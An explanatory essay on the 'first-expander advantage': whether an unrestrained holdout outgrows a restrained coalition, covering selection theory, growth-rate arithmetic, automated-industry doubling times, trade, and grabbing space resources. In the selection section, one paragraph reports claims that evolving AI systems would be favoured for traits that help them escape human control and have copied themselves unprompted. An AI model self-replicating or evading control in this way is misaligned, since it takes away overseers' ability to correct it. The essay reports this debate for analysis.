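# The first-expander advantage: must coordination be universal to halt competitive selection?

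## What does the first-expander argument claim?

The first-expander argument holds that a group of actors who agree to limit their own growth will eventually lose control of the future to any actor that does not limit its growth, however small that actor is at the start. The actors can be companies, states, AI systems or, in the more speculative literature, whole civilisations. If the argument is right, an agreement among most of the major actors will not stop competition from determining what the future looks like.

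In a hypothetical world of a hundred equal-sized actors, ninety-nine sign an agreement to grow by no more than 2 percent a year and spend the rest of their effort on things they care about, such as leisure, safety research or leaving a forest standing. The hundredth does not sign, reinvests everything it earns in expansion and grows by 5 percent a year. It gains on the others every year without anyone attacking anyone, though for years hardly anything seems to change. At these invented growth rates, it outweighs the other ninety-nine combined after about 160 years, and from then on its actions cause most of what happens in the world.

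The ninety-nine form a restrained coalition, which gives up some growth for other aims. The hundredth is a holdout, meaning any actor not restrained by the coalition's limits, whether it refused to join, left, cheated or was excluded. The holdout's lasting gain is the first-expander advantage. It is called "first" because a head start can have the same effect as a higher growth rate where whoever takes resources keeps them.

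### Selection without genes

The process in the example is competitive selection, in which the types of actor that grow or spread fastest come to hold most resources, whatever anyone prefers. It requires variation among actors, some inheritance from one period to the next, and different growth rates between types. The biologist Richard Lewontin formulated these conditions for organisms. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that they hold just as well for products, institutions and AI agents, because inheritance only requires each version to take something from the one before, not genes or exact copying. One of his examples is the web browser Internet Explorer, which had the backing of Microsoft's monopoly but lost users as it failed to keep up with the web. Microsoft's replacement runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

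Political communities also fit the pattern. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi interprets the spread of farming this way. Farmers got more food from the same amount of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were also sicker and more malnourished than foragers, so most people probably would not have chosen this future if they had been able to choose.

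The Price equation, a general result about how traits change in frequency, makes the mechanism exact. Give every unit of resources a score z, which is 1 if a coalition member owns it and 0 if the holdout does. The average of z is then the coalition's share. Write f for the factor by which a unit's owner grows in a year, and f̄ for the average of f. If nobody changes type,

change in the coalition's share = Cov(f, z) / f̄

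In the example, the covariance is negative because restrained owners grow more slowly, and the coalition loses about 0.03 of a percentage point in the first year. The loss is tiny, but the covariance stays negative every year. It is zero only if restraint doesn't affect growth or if only one type of actor exists. Universal coverage, the condition that the limits bind every actor able to expand, is appealing because it leaves only one type, so there are no differences for selection to act on.

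The full equation has another term, for traits that change in transmission. That term could be large for AI, so we can't take for granted that self-designing AIs inherit their predecessors' traits. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI systems that design their own successors, with humans deciding how much computing power each program's descendants receive. Growth rates in this model need not rise, because a line of programs can keep designing worse and worse successors. Harris proves that the population converges on the highest reachable fitness only after adding two assumptions: fitness has a ceiling, and every program has at least a fixed minimum chance of founding a line of descendants just like itself.

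Where inheritance does hold, AI can speed the process up. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares populations that adapt by natural selection alone, populations that also pass on what individuals have learned, and agents that generate and test variants of themselves. Selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best-adapted type is rare at the start. With inherited learning, the time no longer depends on how rare that type was, and agents that test their own variants adapt faster still, provided the learning works well enough. This makes a coalition's task harder, because a holdout that doesn't start out with the fastest-growing way of life can search for it.

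Biologists and philosophers disagree about how far this applies to current AI. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argue in a 2026 paper, as summarized in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, that AI systems may soon meet all the criteria for Darwinian evolution. If control over their reproduction is imperfect, the summary adds, selection will most strongly favor traits that help them escape it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objects in *What Does AI Want?* that today's systems are domesticated because people decide which models spread, so a model has no stake in its own propagation. He would still ban the release of self-replicating agents. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that AI systems have already copied themselves without being explicitly prompted to, which opens a route out of domestication.

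The first-expander argument can hold whether or not developers keep control of their models. Suppose a hundred laboratories each control their models perfectly, as a breeder controls dogs. The laboratory whose models earn the most can still buy the most computers and train the most successors, so controlling the models leaves the competition among laboratories unchanged.

### Why local restraint fails

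The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early and unusually complete version of the argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which had circulated as a draft in May 2001. He imagines a future population of "uploads", minds that run on computers after a detailed scan of a human brain. In one scenario, competitive uploads hire out more and more of their mental functions to specialised modules, until the economy is very productive but contains nothing conscious. In another, consciousness survives, but non-stop drudgery is the only way to earn a living. The losers in both scenarios are what Bostrom calls eudaemonic agents, who keep their consciousness and their hobbyist interests although neither earns them anything. He asks what anyone could do about these outcomes if they turned out to be the default, but does not predict that they will occur.

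Selection may not be so hostile to what people value. Beren (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, points out that human values came out of Malthusian competition, in which populations press against the limits of their resources. Bostrom had already given some reasons not to rely on that record. Much flamboyant display in nature serves to attract mates, but uploads can reproduce without mates. An upload could also prove its fitness by hiring an auditor, without needing a display like the peacock's tail. I don't think either side can settle this by reasoning alone, and the first-expander argument in its simplest form does not depend on it.

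The argument depends on a distinction between two ways of losing. In the ordinary ecological sense, the slower type dies out as the faster type gradually takes its resources. But the slower type might also survive indefinitely in undiminished numbers while its share of the population and of total wealth shrinks towards nothing. Bostrom regards this as a disaster too, because the fast growers use up space, sunlight and matter that could have served better purposes. But he later allows that fast-growing agents could be good for everyone else on balance if they enlarge the total by enough, even as they reduce the others' share of it. The harm is therefore the loss of resources that the coalition would otherwise have had, which a falling percentage measures only roughly.

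Bostrom sees only two possible remedies. The obvious one is to prevent fast-growing types from arising. This looks feasible for random copying errors, since error-correcting codes and repeated checks could make copies of an upload as reliable as anyone likes. But new types also come from recombined modules, enhancement, ordinary growing up and new ideas. Blocking all of these might require a completely static society, which few people would want. Worse, the starting population already contains people who would happily copy themselves many times and give up leisure to get ahead, and Bostrom finds no practical and ethical way to remove them.

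The other remedy is to change what the environment rewards. A society could tax the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidise the eudaemonic way of life, so that outsourcing continues where it is most useful and the eudaemonic type still thrives. Bostrom thinks free markets would not do this on their own. The fast growers might rob the others or capture their governments, values might drift over the generations, and everyone would leave others to pay for the survival of eudaemonic life.

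Taxes and subsidies need an authority to impose them. Suppose one country adopts the policy while others hold out. The eudaemonic type does well inside that country, but the policy lowers its total output. Rival countries that pursue only output therefore outgrow it, and the selection it had restrained at home resumes among countries. In the long run the restrained country becomes marginal, disappears or repeals its policy. A government that foresees this has reason to drop the policy immediately.

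Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain. Because a singleton has no external competitors, selection cannot start again at a higher level. A singleton could be a world government, a sufficiently powerful machine, a stable alliance of leading powers or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. All of these could solve global coordination problems. But Bostrom acknowledges that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it, and no better civilisation remains to overtake it or take in its refugees.

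### The argument in five premises

Without the uploads, the argument comes down to five premises.

1. Growth rates differ. At least one actor with the means to expand must grow faster than the coalition's limits allow. This is easy to satisfy when there are many actors. If each of a hundred independently has a 99 percent chance of complying, the chance that at least one does not is about 63 percent.

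2. Restraint costs growth. The limits must slow the coalition down even after counting what its members gain from working together. A coalition that saves on weapons and duplicated research might outgrow a lone holdout while keeping to its rules. Bostrom's argument makes the same exception, for local policies that happen to maximise a country's productivity.

3. The difference persists. The gap must last long enough to compound. The holdout has to keep its habits, and the coalition must not catch up through technological diffusion, the spread of a leader's inventions by trade, copying or theft. Assadi adds that rapid technological change itself weakens selection, because a practice that pays at one level of technology may not pay at the next. That protection could lapse if progress slows.

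4. Resources stay open to the taker. There must be unclaimed resources left, or owners who cannot hold on to what they have. If every resource has an owner and defence is cheap, the holdout can expand only by trading or by making better use of what it already owns.

5. Nobody stops the holdout. The coalition must lack the power or the will to intervene, or must notice too late. This premise fails if the coalition has overwhelming power, meaning that it can stop any holdout whether or not the holdout has agreed to anything.

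If all five hold for long enough, the holdout's share of resources approaches 100%. The holdout need not be hostile, large, or aware that it is in a race. For the coalition to go extinct, the holdout must also be able to seize what coalition members already own and are trying to defend.

### What could block it

Assadi finds three conditions that could, in principle, prevent an "evolutionary future", one that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future is defined by the lack of choice and need not be bad.

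A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a central authority. Assadi's small-scale example is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey, where licensed fishers drew lots for numbered spots, moved along one spot each day and enforced the rules themselves. A third possibility is a strong defensive advantage, a state of technology in which holding resources is much easier than taking them. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands had something like this until farmers had ships good enough to reach them. Defensive advantage is the real addition to Bostrom's list because, unlike the other two, it lets people safely ignore their competitors instead of coordinating with them.

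Assadi then turns the three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi supplies no numbers, so these inputs are illustrative. If the chance of no world government is 70 percent, the chance of no strong coordination in that case is 60 percent, and the chance of no strong defensive advantage after both failures is 50 percent, the product is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21. Assadi also adjusts for the possibility that humanity goes extinct, or loses power to uncontrolled AI, before any of this can happen. A 10 percent chance of that lowers the bound to 0.21 × 0.9, or about 19 percent.

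To get the formula's bound below 1 percent while spreading their confidence evenly, someone would have to put each of the three factors below about 0.215. They would have to be nearly 80 percent sure of a world government, equally sure that strong coordination would appear without one, and equally sure that defence would win out if both were missing. A person could hold all three beliefs, but Assadi's point is that this is a lot of confidence to have about the distant future.

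The bound assumes, as Assadi states, that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions are absent. The five premises show how that could be wrong. Technological diffusion might keep closing the gap, or restraint might slow growth only a little, and the formula includes neither possibility. Someone who puts the chance of such exceptions at 20 percent, again only for illustration, should lower the 19 percent to about 15. The probability could also be higher, which is why Assadi writes an inequality. A world government might fail to use its power, or might not last. One that held together for a million years and then broke up into competing states would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time that the Earth can still support life.

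## How quickly would an unrestrained minority overtake a restrained majority?

In the hundred-actor example, the holdout takes about 160 years to outweigh the other ninety-nine. A real coalition could have much more or much less time, depending mainly on the gap between the growth rates. The holdout's starting size matters little if both sides grow at steady rates, but a great deal if bigger economies grow faster.

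### Steady growth

Let the coalition start at size C and grow at a continuous rate g, and let the holdout start at size H and grow at a higher rate h. After t years their sizes are Ce^(gt) and He^(ht). Setting these equal and taking logarithms gives the time at which the holdout draws level:

t = ln(C/H) / (h − g)

Suppose the coalition starts with 99 percent of the world's productive resources and doubles them every year, while the holdout starts with 1 percent and doubles every six months. The holdout then gains one doubling on the coalition each year. It has to make up a factor of 99, or about 6.6 doublings, so it catches up after about 6.6 years. If its starting share were 10,000 times smaller, at one part in a million, it would catch up after about 20 years, which is only three times as long.

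The time to overtake depends only logarithmically on the holdout's starting size, so at these rates, each tenfold cut in that size delays overtaking by about 3.3 years. Halving the difference in growth rates has a much stronger effect, because it doubles the wait.

| Holdout's starting share | Coalition doubles every 12 months, holdout every 6 | Coalition every 20 months, holdout every 12 | Coalition every 12 months, holdout every 11 |
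|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 3.2 years | 7.9 years | 35 years |
| 1 percent | 6.6 years | 17 years | 73 years |
| 0.1 percent | 10 years | 25 years | 110 years |
| One part in a million | 20 years | 50 years | 220 years |

The holdout looks unimportant for much of this time. At the fastest rates in the table, a holdout that starts with a 1 percent share has about 7 percent after three years and 24 percent after five. Its share passes half during the seventh year and reaches 99 percent less than seven years after that.

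A head start, unlike a higher growth rate, gives an actor a constant proportional lead. If everyone doubles yearly, an actor that begins two years early stays four times as large as an otherwise identical rival. A holdout with 1/99 of a coalition's starting size, growing at the same rate, would need a head start of about 6.6 years to match it.

### How fast could automated industry double?

Recent estimates put the doubling time of an economy run by AI and robots at around a year. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) starts from American manufacturing, which adds about one dollar of value a year for every two dollars of plant and equipment. If all that value became new plant and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Running factories day and night under AI management could cut this to a year or less.

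Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026) gets a similar figure from much more detailed data. Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other. Binder uses the American tables to work out how fast 398 industries, plus robots and computing, could grow together if they reinvested everything they made. He allows for costlier mining and for construction delays, but assumes no new technology beyond automation. In his model, the economy doubles every 1.2 years if plants run at emergency levels, and every nine months if they never stop. If some output goes to consumption, his illustrative doubling times rise to 2.2 and 1.2 years.

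An economy would need several years to reach these rates, because today's factories make too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and another two to double again.

Present-day production offers only a partial check. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and were doubling their output every six months, but the trend is hard to trust because the base is so small. Output of robotic arms, a mature product, doubles about every eight years. Based on past surges in production, such as American fighter planes in the Second World War and drones for the war in Ukraine, they think a rush of demand could make output of mature robot types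 double every 10 to 16 months.

New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The world's supply of precision gearboxes would also cap humanoid production at about 500,000 a year until suppliers expanded. But Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build more robots, the feedback loop behind the one-year estimates. Those estimates are still calculations, since nobody has seen a whole economy double annually.

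How soon a holdout catches up depends on how much restraint slows the coalition's growth. Binder calculates that an automated economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. If the coalition did this while a 1 percent holdout reinvested everything and doubled yearly, the holdout would catch up in about 17 years. If the coalition refused automation altogether and kept doubling every 30 years, roughly the recent pace, the holdout would catch up about 7 years after fully automating its industry. Binder doubts that such a refusal could hold everywhere. He argues that almost any country could build an automated economy, and that the first to allow one would be vastly richer within a few years.

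### When bigger economies grow faster

These estimates mostly hold technology fixed, but robots should get cheaper as factories make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from the record of other industries that the number of robots will double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles, which would make the growth superexponential.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, examines what superexponential growth would do to the balance between countries. He illustrates it with a hyperbolic formula:

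Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

If an economy's growth rate is kY, where Y is its current output and k is its growth coefficient, then an economy with the same k and twice the output grows twice as fast. Starting from output Y0, an economy would reach infinite output at t = 1/(kY0). No real economy can do that, but the formula still shows which economy pulls ahead while growth is accelerating.

If the coalition has 99 units of output and initially grows 10 percent a year, its output in the formula becomes infinite in year ten. A holdout with one unit and the same coefficient initially grows 0.1 percent a year and is only 1 percent larger by year ten, or 2 percent larger if its coefficient is doubled. To overtake the coalition, the holdout needs a coefficient more than 99 times as large, whereas under steady growth it needed only a slightly higher growth rate and enough time.

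Under both formulas, whoever grows faster at the outset has the advantage. Under steady growth, that can be a tiny actor, because its growth rate depends on how it uses its output, not on how much it has. In Davidson's formula, size raises the growth rate, so the 1 percent holdout starts with a 99-fold handicap.

Many cases lie between these two. If an economy has to double n times before its growth rate doubles, the holdout's coefficient must exceed the coalition's by a factor of (C/H)^(1/n). Davidson's formula is the case n = 1. For a holdout with 1 percent of the world, the required factor is 99 at n = 1, about 4.6 at n = 3 and about 2.5 at n = 5, the slow end of Davidson and Hadshar's range.

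A holdout that reinvests everything while the coalition reinvests half would have a factor of roughly 2, which is too small even at n = 5. But people today consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If the coalition kept doing so after automation, the factor would be about 5, just enough at n = 3. So modest changes in the assumptions decide whether the 1 percent holdout wins. A holdout with one part in a million would need a factor of at least 16, which it could hardly reach by saving more.

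### Trade and copying

The calculation so far treats each side as a closed economy. Once countries trade, the relevant size is that of the trading bloc. Davidson points out that the United States, with about 25 percent of world output, could not outgrow the rest of the world alone, because the countries producing the other 75 percent could trade with each other and grow faster. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, though the winning bloc's members might later split and repeat the process.

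He thinks a leader in AI could plausibly cross that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable gain from AI would raise the United States' share to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

A coalition with 99 percent of the world easily passes the threshold, but it must also exclude the holdout from its trade. If the two sides trade freely, the holdout benefits from the scale of the whole world economy. If both growth rates then rise with the size of the world economy rather than the size of each side, the holdout's small size no longer holds it back, and whichever side reinvests more gains on the other, as under steady growth.

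Cutting off trade would reduce a country's output because no country can make everything it needs. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so an isolated America would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more of those chips. Davidson doesn't think this would stop a leader with more than half of world output. Even if a sudden break cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level, the leader would still have more than half of the total. It could also withdraw gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms. With output doubling at least once a year, it would soon make up the loss.

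A small holdout has no such bargaining position. With 1 percent of the world's industry, it would have to reproduce the whole supply chain alone, while the coalition kept nearly all of its trading partners. The steady-growth formula ignores this difficulty because it assumes that the holdout can make more of everything from the first day. An embargo could therefore add years to the times in the table, at least if the holdout did not yet have machines that could make all its other machines.

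Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection to the idea that a leader would outgrow the rest of the world. Copying is easier than inventing, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States in the twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying and improving on American training methods. A leader can guard its software, but rivals can buy its robots and take them apart to learn how they work.

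Companies in the leading country would also want to sell abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. German workers might follow instructions from American AI systems to build robots with German machines, and the next generation of robots would then start out in Germany. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely way for this to happen is for an American-led bloc to extend its controls on chip exports to authoritarian countries.

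Diffusion of technology works against a large leader that wants to stay ahead, but it can help a small holdout facing a large restrained coalition. The holdout can copy what the coalition invents while reinvesting a larger share of its output than the coalition does. Copying the holdout doesn't solve the coalition's problem, because members who learn how the holdout's factories work still can't run such factories at full speed without breaking the agreement.

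### Could one company do it?

Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. In his scenario, a company monopolises the most advanced AI and so controls nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality. The company still needs factories, machines and robots. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, far too much for any company to buy.

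So the company has to build more physical capital. Davidson generously assumes that it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months left before a competitor catches up in AI. If that capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion in nine months, more than everyone else has. This calculation uses the steady-growth formula and assumes the rest of the world doesn't grow. If everyone else's capital doubled every year, the company would need less than one extra month.

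Monthly doubling is the weak point in this scenario. At one doubling a year, the company would need almost nine years even if the rest of the world didn't grow, and it would have to keep its monopoly throughout. Davidson at first thought monthly doubling was unlikely soon after human-level AI arrived, and estimated a doubling time of about a year for that period. He later judged it more plausible because the company might have much more capable AI by then. He still thinks the whole scenario is unlikely, partly because a government would have strong security reasons to step in.

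### When does a lead last?

All these calculations assume that the faster side keeps its advantage. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models when that would happen. Two economic blocs start out equal, except that the leader has a temporary head start in AI. The model tracks the gaps between them in technology, breadth of AI use, computing hardware and capital. Better technology leads to wider use, developers learn from wider use how to improve the technology, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

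If hardware is plentiful, a gap feeds on itself when

βρ > λxλz

Here β measures how much wider use improves technology, and ρ measures how much better technology increases use. The two λs are the rates at which the gaps in technology and in use would change on their own, and they are negative if the follower tends to catch up. In one of Sytsma's examples, both λs are −0.2 and both β and ρ are 0.9, so the feedback term of 0.81 exceeds the catch-up term of 0.04. The leader pulls away even though its inventions spread quickly and its AI never improves itself. In another example, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both λs are −0.25. The feedback term of 0.005 is then smaller than the catch-up term of 0.0625, and the lead fades.

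Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with head starts of 3 to 24 months. The blocs tended to converge in 20 to 24 percent of runs, depending on the settings. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but barely changed how often the blocs converged. So a head start enlarged the lead where the feedback was already strong enough to make it last, but it did not create a lasting lead on its own.

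These percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts, because they depend on how often the model assumes an intelligence explosion, in which a lead in AI technology widens itself. About 96 percent of the runs with a 100-fold gap involved one. Sytsma drew the rate that governs this, λx, uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 63 percent of all runs had a self-widening lead built in. If λx were drawn from a range that made such explosions rare, the same model would produce far fewer extreme outcomes. The inequality is more useful than the percentages because it shows what an observer would have to measure.

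Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower waits until the leader's income is five times its own before trying to hold the leader back. The strongest package of measures prevented a 100-fold gap in about 93 percent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but only about 12 percent of those with one. A coalition could therefore lose its chance to stop a holdout while the holdout is still far from dominant.

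### What stops the arithmetic

The holdout may never catch up if its growth advantage shrinks over time. Suppose its size relative to the coalition doubles every year at first, but this growth advantage halves every four years. Its relative size can then grow by a factor of at most about 55. If it started with 1 percent of the world, it levels off at about 36 percent. If the advantage halves every five years instead, the limit is about 148 and the holdout overtakes the coalition. Diffusion can reduce an advantage that comes from better technology, but an advantage that comes from the coalition's choice to consume more or build less lasts as long as the restraint does.

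Finite resources could also end the race early. Mineral shortages seem unlikely to do so soon, since mining is only about 1 percent of output, but Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar and nuclear power at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

Energy sets a more distant limit. Davidson and Hadshar think world energy use could rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If energy use rises in step with output, the 99-to-1 race at the fastest rates in the table would stay within this limit, because the world economy has grown only about 200-fold when the holdout catches up. In the one-in-a-million race, the coalition would reach the 10,000-fold limit after about 13 years, when the holdout still had only about 1 percent of the total.

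That limit protects the coalition only because the coalition is growing fast enough to fill the available room. If the coalition hardly grows, even a tiny holdout can catch up by the time the world economy has doubled.

Technological progress would also eventually run into physical limits, so Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* calls the infinite progress in simplified models of self-improving AI implausible. Davidson and Hadshar set a rough upper limit on the growth of machines by comparing them to animals. Since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, Davidson and Hadshar put the fastest doubling time for self-replicating industry at days or weeks.

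A leader that reaches the ceiling can no longer extend its lead through better technology, and Davidson expects the others to catch up. He makes an exception for a leader that uses its temporary advantage to seize unclaimed resources, especially in space, because it could keep them after losing its technological lead.

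## Does getting to space resources first create a permanent lead?

A temporary lead in technology could become permanent if the leader used it to take unclaimed resources. Space has far more resources than Earth, and almost none of them are owned, while nearly everything valuable on Earth already has an owner. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and the Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of that. Even this fraction is roughly 9,000 times the energy people use today, close to the 10,000-fold upper limit on energy growth on Earth. Collectors in space that caught a thousandth of the Sun's output and turned a third of it into usable power would supply about 6 billion times today's energy use.

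### Freezing a lead or creating one

Davidson, writing for Forethought, calls this the Grabbing New Resources Argument and distinguishes two versions. In the first, countries take space resources in proportion to their existing wealth. Suppose better technology has given the United States 90 percent of world output. If nobody expands into space, American technology eventually reaches its ceiling, other countries catch up and the United States loses its 90 percent share. If the United States takes 90 percent of the solar system before they catch up, its existing lead becomes permanent.

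In the second version, the grab is winner-takes-all. A country with 60 percent of world output ends up with more than 90 percent of the solar system, so the grab gives it dominance it did not have before. Davidson leaves open which version is more realistic. Other countries might anticipate the grab and refuse to let the leader take everything, though the leader could perhaps win them over by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty.

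If everyone claimed space resources in proportion to their wealth, a holdout would not gain on a restrained coalition. A holdout with 1 percent of the world's wealth would get 1 percent of the solar system, and nothing would be left unclaimed. But this requires the coalition to claim the other 99 percent. If its members have agreed to leave space alone, the holdout can take the whole solar system without competition.

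### Three chances to take control

One model divides this competition into three stages. In the first, an actor could take control of the Earth's resources through advanced AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, actors compete for the Sun's energy in the second stage, and then for the galaxy in the third. The author guesses, without a calculation, that the first stage has about a 70 percent chance of settling the long-term future and the second about 30 percent. The author gives the third almost no chance because whoever controlled the Sun's energy could stop rivals from launching starships.

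The second stage depends on a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The author gives several reasons why going first might help. An early builder could pass itself off as an asteroid-mining company for a while, and catching up with it would get more expensive every year. It could also shade rivals' collectors by placing its own closer to the Sun. Shading seems to me a weak reason to expect a permanent lead, since a latecomer could build even closer. The advantage would go to whoever had the most heat-resistant collectors, who might not be the first to arrive.

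### How a swarm grows

The model's timings originate in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which examines how easily a civilisation could spread between galaxies. Spreading that far would take enormous amounts of energy, so Armstrong and Sandberg worked out how long it would take to dismantle Mercury and turn it into a Dyson swarm. They call their method exploratory engineering, which means considering what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build. They assume full automation and self-replicating machines, which they expect people to be able to develop within the next few millennia. Their estimate excludes the time needed to develop that technology.

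The build begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which receive about 9 billion watts of sunlight. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of this becomes usable power and that a tenth of the usable power goes into launching rock off the planet. Each kilogram takes about 9 million joules to launch, so the panels launch around 34 kilograms a second. Half of that is suitable for collectors, which weigh about 3.9 kilograms per square metre. In a year, the panels therefore launch enough material for more than 130 square kilometres of new collectors.

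The new collectors take five years to make and put in place, then beam power back to Mercury to speed up the digging. The swarm grows in five-year jumps at first, then more smoothly, doubling roughly every eight months. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years. At this pace the swarm would double six times in those four years, so about 98 percent of the mass would leave then. A swarm that caught a thousandth of the Sun's light would be less than seven years from completion.

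A small head start looks valuable in the three-stage model because growth is fast. Near the end of a build lasting about 36 years, the first mover has roughly five times as much energy as the second. If energy doubles every eight months, a head start of about a year and a half is enough to produce that lead.

A follower that stays a fixed proportion behind the leader can hope to catch up only until the material runs out. The table shows the leader's share of the material at that point if both actors start at the same size and double at the same rate.

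| Leader's head start | Both double every month | Both double every 8 months | Both double every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 98 percent | 63 percent | 54 percent |
| 1 year | over 99.9 percent | 74 percent | 59 percent |
| 18 months | over 99.9 percent | 83 percent | 63 percent |
| 4 years | over 99.9 percent | 98 percent | 80 percent |

This partly answers the question Davidson left open. A grab is close to winner-takes-all if the head start lasts many doublings of industry in space, and close to proportional if it lasts less than one. A six-month head start hardly matters if that industry doubles every two years, but it decides nearly everything if the industry doubles every month.

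The cost of catching up grows in proportion to the first mover's collector area. In the three-stage model, that area reaches about 80 times its original size after four years of feedback. If the first mover began with $500 million, a rival that noticed four years later would have to spend about $40 billion to catch up immediately, and might not be able to build and launch that much hardware.

But $40 billion is only twice the budget of the lunar base that NASA is now planning. A coalition with 99 times the holdout's resources, willing to spend the same fraction of them, could afford to match the holdout for about four and a half years after the holdout started. The coalition's size therefore gives it time to respond, but that time would shrink to less than seven months if industry in space doubled every month.

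### The problem of heat

Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate of 31 years to disassemble Mercury may be far too short, because their calculation leaves out most of the effects of waste heat. The blogger thequantummilkman points out in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that a large part of the Sun's output would be going to Mercury by the end of the process. If the Sun's entire output arrived there and turned into heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away, and no known material stays solid much above 4,000 kelvin.

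The machinery therefore limits how much power the miners can use. Suppose they have to radiate one joule of heat for every joule used to lift rock. With Mercury's surface at 4,000 kelvin, taking the planet apart would take about 50 years at full power. At 2,000 kelvin, around the melting point of much of Mercury's material, it would take about 850 years, and at 1,000 kelvin more than 13,000. Mining would reach the power limit after roughly two decades, then continue at a steady pace instead of doubling. An 18-month head start would matter very little over 850 years of mining, unless the leader could keep everyone else off the planet.

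Heat is a problem for dismantling Mercury, but a swarm might not need Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg say the likeliest collector is a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a light frame, whereas their calculation uses enough material for a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. The asteroid belt has less than 1 percent of Mercury's mass, but spread over the same area it would make a layer about seven thousandths of a millimetre thick. Asteroids are also cold, small and far apart, so they lose heat more easily than Mercury.

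Asteroids are also the preferred source in the three-stage model, whose author thinks they hold more than enough material. He expects a full swarm to take between 20 and 60 years, a range he bases partly on an unpublished version of Armstrong and Sandberg's model and admits is his own subjective opinion. Another participant in the discussion thinks it could go much faster. A colony of a billion kilograms that doubled every month would reach the mass of Mercury in about four years, if heat were no obstacle. Nobody has built even a small self-replicating factory in space, so there is no growth record to help choose between these estimates.

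### Would rivals wait?

Critics of the model doubt that anyone would get a useful head start. They argue that a country able to build self-replicating industry in space could presumably build it on Earth too, as could every other country with the same technology. Each would know that a year's delay could be decisive, because it would be like the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century.

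The author replies that a weaker country might still get ahead by putting an extraordinary share of its resources into space while stronger rivals were busy with their economies and security at home. This is plausible, but the reply isn't needed for a restrained coalition, because the critics assume that everyone is racing and the coalition has agreed not to. Its members might have all the technology they needed and still lose several doublings while they argued over whether the holdout's collectors broke any rule.

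Another objection is that one bloc would become dominant on Earth before the race into space began. The world economy could grow by several orders of magnitude before it runs short of energy, and if bigger economies grow faster, one bloc could outgrow the rest in that time. This would often help the coalition, which starts out bigger and would then already control most of the rockets, factories and launch sites. The objection is weaker if growth on Earth stays steady or slows, because a holdout could then gain more by moving into space early than by competing on Earth.

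The idea of building a swarm in secret has drawn the sharpest criticism. The author argues that thin collectors turned edge-on to the Earth would be almost invisible, and that the far side of the Sun is hard to watch. But he gives only about a 20 percent chance that someone could hide such a project, and thinks it would not stay hidden for long. A critic replies that most of the necessary technology doesn't exist yet, and that combining the work of the separate, underfunded groups developing parts of it would take a research programme bigger than Apollo, which nobody could run discreetly. The critic seems right about the years before the technology exists. A working asteroid-mining industry would weaken the objection, because a company could then start a swarm with equipment that everyone was used to seeing.

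### Could the first mover shut everyone else in?

A head start would matter much more if the first actor to leave could stop others from following. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) examines whether orbital debris, created accidentally or deliberately, could do this. This rough research note looks about two decades ahead and reaches tentative conclusions.

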